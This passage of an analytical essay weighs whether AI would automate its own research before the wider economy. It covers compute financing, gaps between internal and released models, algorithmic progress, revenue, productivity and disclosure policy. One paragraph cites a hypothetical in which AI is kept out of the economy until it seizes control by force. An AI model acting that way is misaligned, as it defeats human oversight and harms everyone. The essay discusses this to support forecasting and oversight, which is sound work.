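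Naam's claim that progress shows no sign of accelerating has held up worst. Less than six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns.

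But this evidence doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself on fixed chips, because computing power was growing throughout. Ord shows that nobody can confirm an explosion from a limited stretch of data without strong assumptions about what comes next. For example, monthly growth that rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent is accelerating, but continuing that pattern would never produce infinite growth at a finite date.

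In an essay that Smith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, because both fields let AI check its answers and practise thousands of times. But AI can check a proof without training a large model. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) takes a position close to the research-first view. He predicts superintelligence by 2030 but argues that today's models can't automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic learning abilities.

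### Who pays for the chips

An AI company can write better algorithms by itself, but its chips, electricity and capital come from outside. AI companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and the world's stock of AI computing power about 3.3-fold. Revenue growing that fast could roughly keep up with spending on chips, especially because each dollar buys more computation every year.

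These growth rates don't show how much of the cost of frontier training was covered by customers in 2026. Investors can pay the rest for as long as they expect large sales later. Companies may also put research ahead of revenue. Smith's introduction to Naam's essay includes a post reporting that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company ranks AI that can do AI research above models that sell.

The stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows about tenfold. If the money for additional chips ran out and the stock stopped growing, software would have to improve about 2.1 times as fast to maintain that growth. In Cotra's simple model, where researchers and computing power matter equally, that would take about 4.4 times as much output from researchers.

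Cotra's calculation for Anthropic in October gave a gain of four to nine times. If that is right, AI's help with research might already be enough to offset a freeze in the chip supply for a while. It would stop being enough as ideas got harder to find, unless AI kept taking over more of the research.

A fall in revenue could be worse than a freeze. A company that owns its chips could move some to research when its customers no longer needed them, but a company that rents chips might have to give some up. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that if AI were instead adding trillions of dollars to the economy, demand could push up the price of chips. Automating ordinary work would then bring in more money for research but also increase competition for chips.

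A research-first takeoff could continue after the money for new chips ran out if r is above 1 and labour can easily replace experiments. If labour can't replace experiments at all, research effort would stay flat no matter how many AI researchers the company ran. In that case, with r at 1.5, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by doublings of 19 and 30 months. By then the company would have an AI able to do all of its software research, and a strong incentive to find out what other work customers would pay for.

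## Signs that would tell a research-first takeoff from an economy-first one

If an AI company could no longer afford new chips, its staff would learn within months whether automated researchers could keep progress going. Outsiders might take much longer to find out because they have to rely on indirect signs. Some of the most visible signs, such as heavy spending on data centres, look much the same whether AI automates research or the rest of the economy first.

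### Models that stay inside the company

A company whose main advantage is AI that does research may keep its best model to itself for longer. For this reason, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests tracking the gap between the models a company uses and the models it releases. In an economy-first takeoff the gap should stay small, because the company earns its money by getting each new model to customers quickly.

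The gap between AI companies' internal and public models now seems large. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of what these models can do is already public. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. As early as August, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model called "Model 2", which seemed stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

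A company that cared most about research would behave this way, but so would any company that thought its product was dangerous. Mills's sources say many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. That worry would apply even if the models were no better at AI research than at other work.

The gap affects the order of automation, whatever its cause. Staff can use an unreleased model for research immediately, while an accounting firm can't use it. Safety rules that cover only releases would therefore delay automation of the wider economy but let AI research continue. Mills also describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell access through products for particular fields, such as science. The order would then depend partly on which products the companies chose to build.

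Outsiders learn about this gap mainly through leaks and occasional announcements, though a few evaluators have more direct access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study that spring.

People outside the AI companies have to judge from released models, which show what a company could do some time ago. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. If a company releases its models six months after it starts using them, public scores lag its internal ones by about 7 points. If progress doubles in speed, the same delay produces a 14-point lag. If the company stops releasing its best models, the public trend could flatten just as its research speeds up.

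### Computing power and algorithms

Another sign is how a company divides its chips between research and customers. The share going to AI researchers and their experiments should grow if research is automated first, while the share used to serve customers should grow if ordinary work is automated first.

The company knows these figures day by day, but they are easy to misread. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI systems doing research need so few chips to run that OpenAI could automate most of its research without visibly changing the overall division of computing power. Experiments use far more, but companies ran large experiments long before AI could help with them. It would be more useful to compare the computing power used for experiments AI designed with that used for experiments people designed, as Toner and colleagues suggest. This comparison would also show how far managers trust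 AI's research taste.

Safety rules can also change how chips are allocated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week after the company restricted work on its Astra model. Teams used the freed chips for other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. If a safety rule blocked a release, chips meant for customers might similarly move to research. Research's share of chips would then rise even if AI were doing no more of the research.

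Algorithmic progress is harder to measure but is better evidence of whether AI research is being automated before the rest of the economy. In a research-first takeoff, algorithms should improve faster than growth in staff and chips can explain. In Cotra's simple model, a company that doubles both its staff and its chips for experiments should double its pace of software progress. If the pace quadruples instead, AI would have to be making each researcher about four times as productive. In an economy-first takeoff, progress should stay much closer to what the extra staff and chips would produce without AI.

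METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, is the best public evidence of this kind, but Anthropic redacted the underlying estimates of algorithmic progress. A new training method could also cause a burst of progress that has little to do with automation, so one year of fast progress isn't enough to show that automation is the cause.

Companies have started to publish a related measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI released loss curves for its models in November, and Anthropic did so on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that companies rarely share such data. Loss can fall because of more chips as well as better algorithms, so outsiders would also need to know how much computation went into each model. Pretraining loss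 also leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, so AI could get much better at research while the slope of the loss curve barely changed.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked. Before June, total agent time was less than total human working time. OpenAI says it met its target of having an automated research intern by September, meaning a system that can carry out well-specified tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days.

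Agent time is a poor measure of output, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still counts as a full day. In OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention. But OpenAI also found that use of coding agents grew faster among its researchers than in its other teams, which bears directly on whether research is automated first. Those teams work for the same employer and can presumably use much the same models, so slow adoption by cautious employers can't explain the difference. Coding agents naturally suit people who write code, though, so it would be more informative to compare success rates on research with success rates on, say, the finance team's work.

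### Revenue, chips and robots

In an economy-first takeoff, AI revenue from customers in many industries should reach a large share of GDP before AI can do most AI research. In a research-first takeoff, revenue could stay small until after that point. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson sets the threshold for a significant economic impact at AI that adds about $5 trillion a year to world output, or roughly 5 percent.

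Outsiders can see revenue within months, especially now that Anthropic is listed and must publish quarterly accounts. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

Much of that seemingly sharp acceleration may come from adding up companies that grow at different rates. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. Suppose one company has $8 billion in revenue that triples each year, while another has $2 billion that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.4-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 8.1-fold in the third, even though each company's growth rate stays the same.

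Revenue can also understate what AI does because, as Todd points out, competition from open models probably keeps prices below the value customers get. Fast revenue growth fits both paths, since a company with automated researchers would have better models to sell. Who buys AI therefore matters more than total revenue. But if AI revenue rose well above 2 percent of GDP, which Jones gives as roughly the size of the whole software sector, sales to programmers would be unlikely to account for it.

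Spending on chips and power is even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Investors would fund this whether they expected AI to do office work or AI research. The spending appears in company accounts within months, but data centres and power stations take years to build, so it reflects what investors believed some time ago.

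Spending would become a much more informative sign if it stopped growing. If algorithmic progress kept accelerating after that, the software feedback loop would be the likely cause. If progress slowed too, the loop would look too weak to sustain itself.

Orders for robots and machine tools are a better sign of an economy-first takeoff than orders for chips. An AI company can automate its software research without buying robots, but ordinary production can't expand very far without them. Binder's estimates start from an economy with few autonomous robots, so a boom in orders from construction and manufacturing would stand out. Such a boom could also come late in a research-first takeoff, after automated researchers had worked out how to control robots, so observers would need to know how much AI research was already automated when the orders began.

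### Productivity, jobs and Christiano's test

An economy-first takeoff should also raise output per hour in industries such as retail, insurance and healthcare. If growth in US labour productivity doubled from its usual rate of about 2 percent a year, output per hour after three years would be about 12 percent higher, instead of 6 percent. Statisticians would probably need most of that time to be confident that the faster growth wasn't an ordinary boom, and they revise their first estimates.

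Job figures come out every month, but the dispute over young programmers' jobs shows how hard it is to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates and past overhiring. Employment may not fall if people move to tasks AI can't do. Most employers still use AI lightly, which fits both a research-first and an economy-first takeoff, since the cause could be slow deployment or skills AI still lacks.

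In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted a slow takeoff by the GDP-doubling test, meaning that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. He reasoned that many developers are trying to build useful AI, and that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best one. Somebody should therefore have very useful AI before anybody has AI that transforms everything, and the economy should already be growing fast when transformative AI arrives.

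Economic history gives the prediction some support. A takeoff would fail the test only if the time output takes to double dropped from more than four years to one year or less without a four-year doubling in between. Davidson's table in the *Takeoff speeds report* shows the doubling time falling from 539 years around 1500 to 223 around 1820, 83 around 1870 and 33 around 1913. Each of these drops was between two- and threefold, and every later one was less than twofold. A drop of more than fourfold may have happened once, around the invention of farming. Davidson expects a couple of three- or fourfold drops during takeoff, and puts the chance of a drop above eightfold at more than 20 percent.

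In Davidson's simulations, the four-year doubling comes first 74 percent of the time under his main assumptions, and 49 percent if AI needs less training. Later revisions to the model's inputs sharply lowered the estimate of how much training AI needs, so the lower figure is probably closer to what the model would now give. The simulations leave out deployment lags, which could raise or lower these percentages. Growth would rise gradually if governments loosened restrictions on AI over decades, but it could jump if better AI were also quicker to adopt.

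If output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, that wouldn't prove that the wider economy was automated first. AI could take over research in a year and then spread slowly through regulated industries, which might produce the same pattern. A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would be stronger evidence of a research-first takeoff, because it is hard to see how AI could do a large share of ordinary work for years without much effect on output. Even then, employers might have had capable AI and been slow to use it.

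The test also yields a result very late. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now, and nobody could confirm it until the four years were over. Davidson also uses an earlier marker, the time from 5 percent growth to 20 percent. In his data, world growth last exceeded 5 percent in 2006, so another such year would be notable unless the economy was recovering from a war or disaster.

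Daniel Kokotajlo objects that GDP growth would speed up too late to serve as a warning. AI could become dangerous, or give one company overwhelming power, while output is still growing at its usual rate. Davidson accepts that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities. In his extreme example, regulations keep AI out of the economy until it seizes control by force. This is a good reason to track capabilities as well as GDP. The objection is weaker for an economy-first takeoff, where output rises while people still do much of the research.

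### Proposals for measurement

The CSET workshop listed three groups of indicators. The first covers broad abilities, such as completing long tasks, handling messy ones, and learning new facts and skills on the job. The second consists of benchmarks ordered from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. The third covers what happens inside companies, including how they divide research spending, whom they hire, and how large a task they hand to AI.

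Toner and colleagues mark three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and researchers' impressions. They also mark the gap between internal and released models as feasible to measure.

AI may show little progress on the ladder's strategy rung until shortly before it can do everything, so that rung gives almost no warning. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. By late 2026, AI was doing most of the engineering and a growing share of the experiments at leading companies, but high-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced.

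The workshop participants doubted that such data would settle their disagreements. People who expect slow progress can argue that the tasks AI has taken over were unusually easy to specify and check, while those who expect fast progress can dismiss a failure, such as clumsiness with a mouse and keyboard, as a problem with the software around the model. Both replies are sometimes right, so an indicator is most useful if people say beforehand what result would change their minds.

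Almost everything on the list measures AI research, so increases across those measures wouldn't show that research was being automated ahead of other work. To help determine the order, Toner and colleagues propose tracking whether AI needs less data to learn unfamiliar tasks as it automates more AI research. If it does, automated research should soon help automate other jobs, but if every new occupation still takes a large collection of examples, research could stay ahead for years.

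Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, has a shorter list: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three, including the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision. The company also plans to give outside evaluators the same access as its internal risk teams.

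When the workshop report came out in January, public information was patchy and almost entirely voluntary. The companies now publish much more, but they still choose what to release. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement to publicly track progress towards self-improving AI. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research budgets between people, experiments and AI researchers, because economists need those figures to estimate the returns to research. Neither company's published measures include this full breakdown.

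The table gives a rough reading of each sign.

| Sign | If research comes first | If the wider economy comes first | Reading in December 2026 | Path it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal and released models | Large and growing | Small | Large, according to Mills, partly for safety reasons | Both, leaning research first |
| Division of computing power | More for research | More for customers | A snapshot from Anthropic, too little to show a trend | Unclear |
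| Algorithmic progress beyond growth in staff and chips | Fast | Modest | Probably fast at Anthropic; little evidence elsewhere | Research first |
| AI revenue as a share of GDP | Can stay small | Large, from many industries | Growing severalfold a year | Both |
| Productivity and jobs outside technology | Little change at first | Early, widespread change | Most employers use AI lightly | Both |
| Spending on chips and power | High while investors are hopeful | High as sales grow | Very high | Both |
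| Robots and machine tools | Late boom | Earlier boom | Few autonomous robots | Both |
| Christiano's test | May fail | Likely to pass | Output still takes over 20 years to double | Both |

### Who would know first

In an economy-first takeoff, evidence of AI's progress is spread across millions of workplaces. Employers see what AI can do, workers see it take over their tasks, and official statistics eventually reflect the change. The public could have years of warning before growth became explosive. But the worked example allows for a sudden late acceleration in software, which would still begin inside a few companies, where outsiders might miss it.

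In a research-first takeoff, AI companies hold nearly all the information from the start. Toner and colleagues describe a possible "major strategic surprise", in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret and outsiders notice only when the resulting systems start to act in the world. How much warning outsiders get then depends on what companies disclose and what employees are willing to reveal. The workshop report notes that most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but a dangerous acceleration may be legal. California's SB 53 is an exception because it includes protections specifically for employees of frontier AI companies.

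Outside evaluators shorten the delay but can't remove it. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, then during METR's 11-week study it made as much progress as it used to make in about five months. METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. Full access would therefore give governments earlier warning, but they might still have to act before anyone could confidently tell which kind of takeoff was under way.

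Governments could require more disclosure, though Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded, for example by giving their lawyers more say over what to share. One option in their report is for companies to give governments detailed figures in confidence and publish a more general version. The public would then depend on officials to recognise a research-first takeoff and say so in time.
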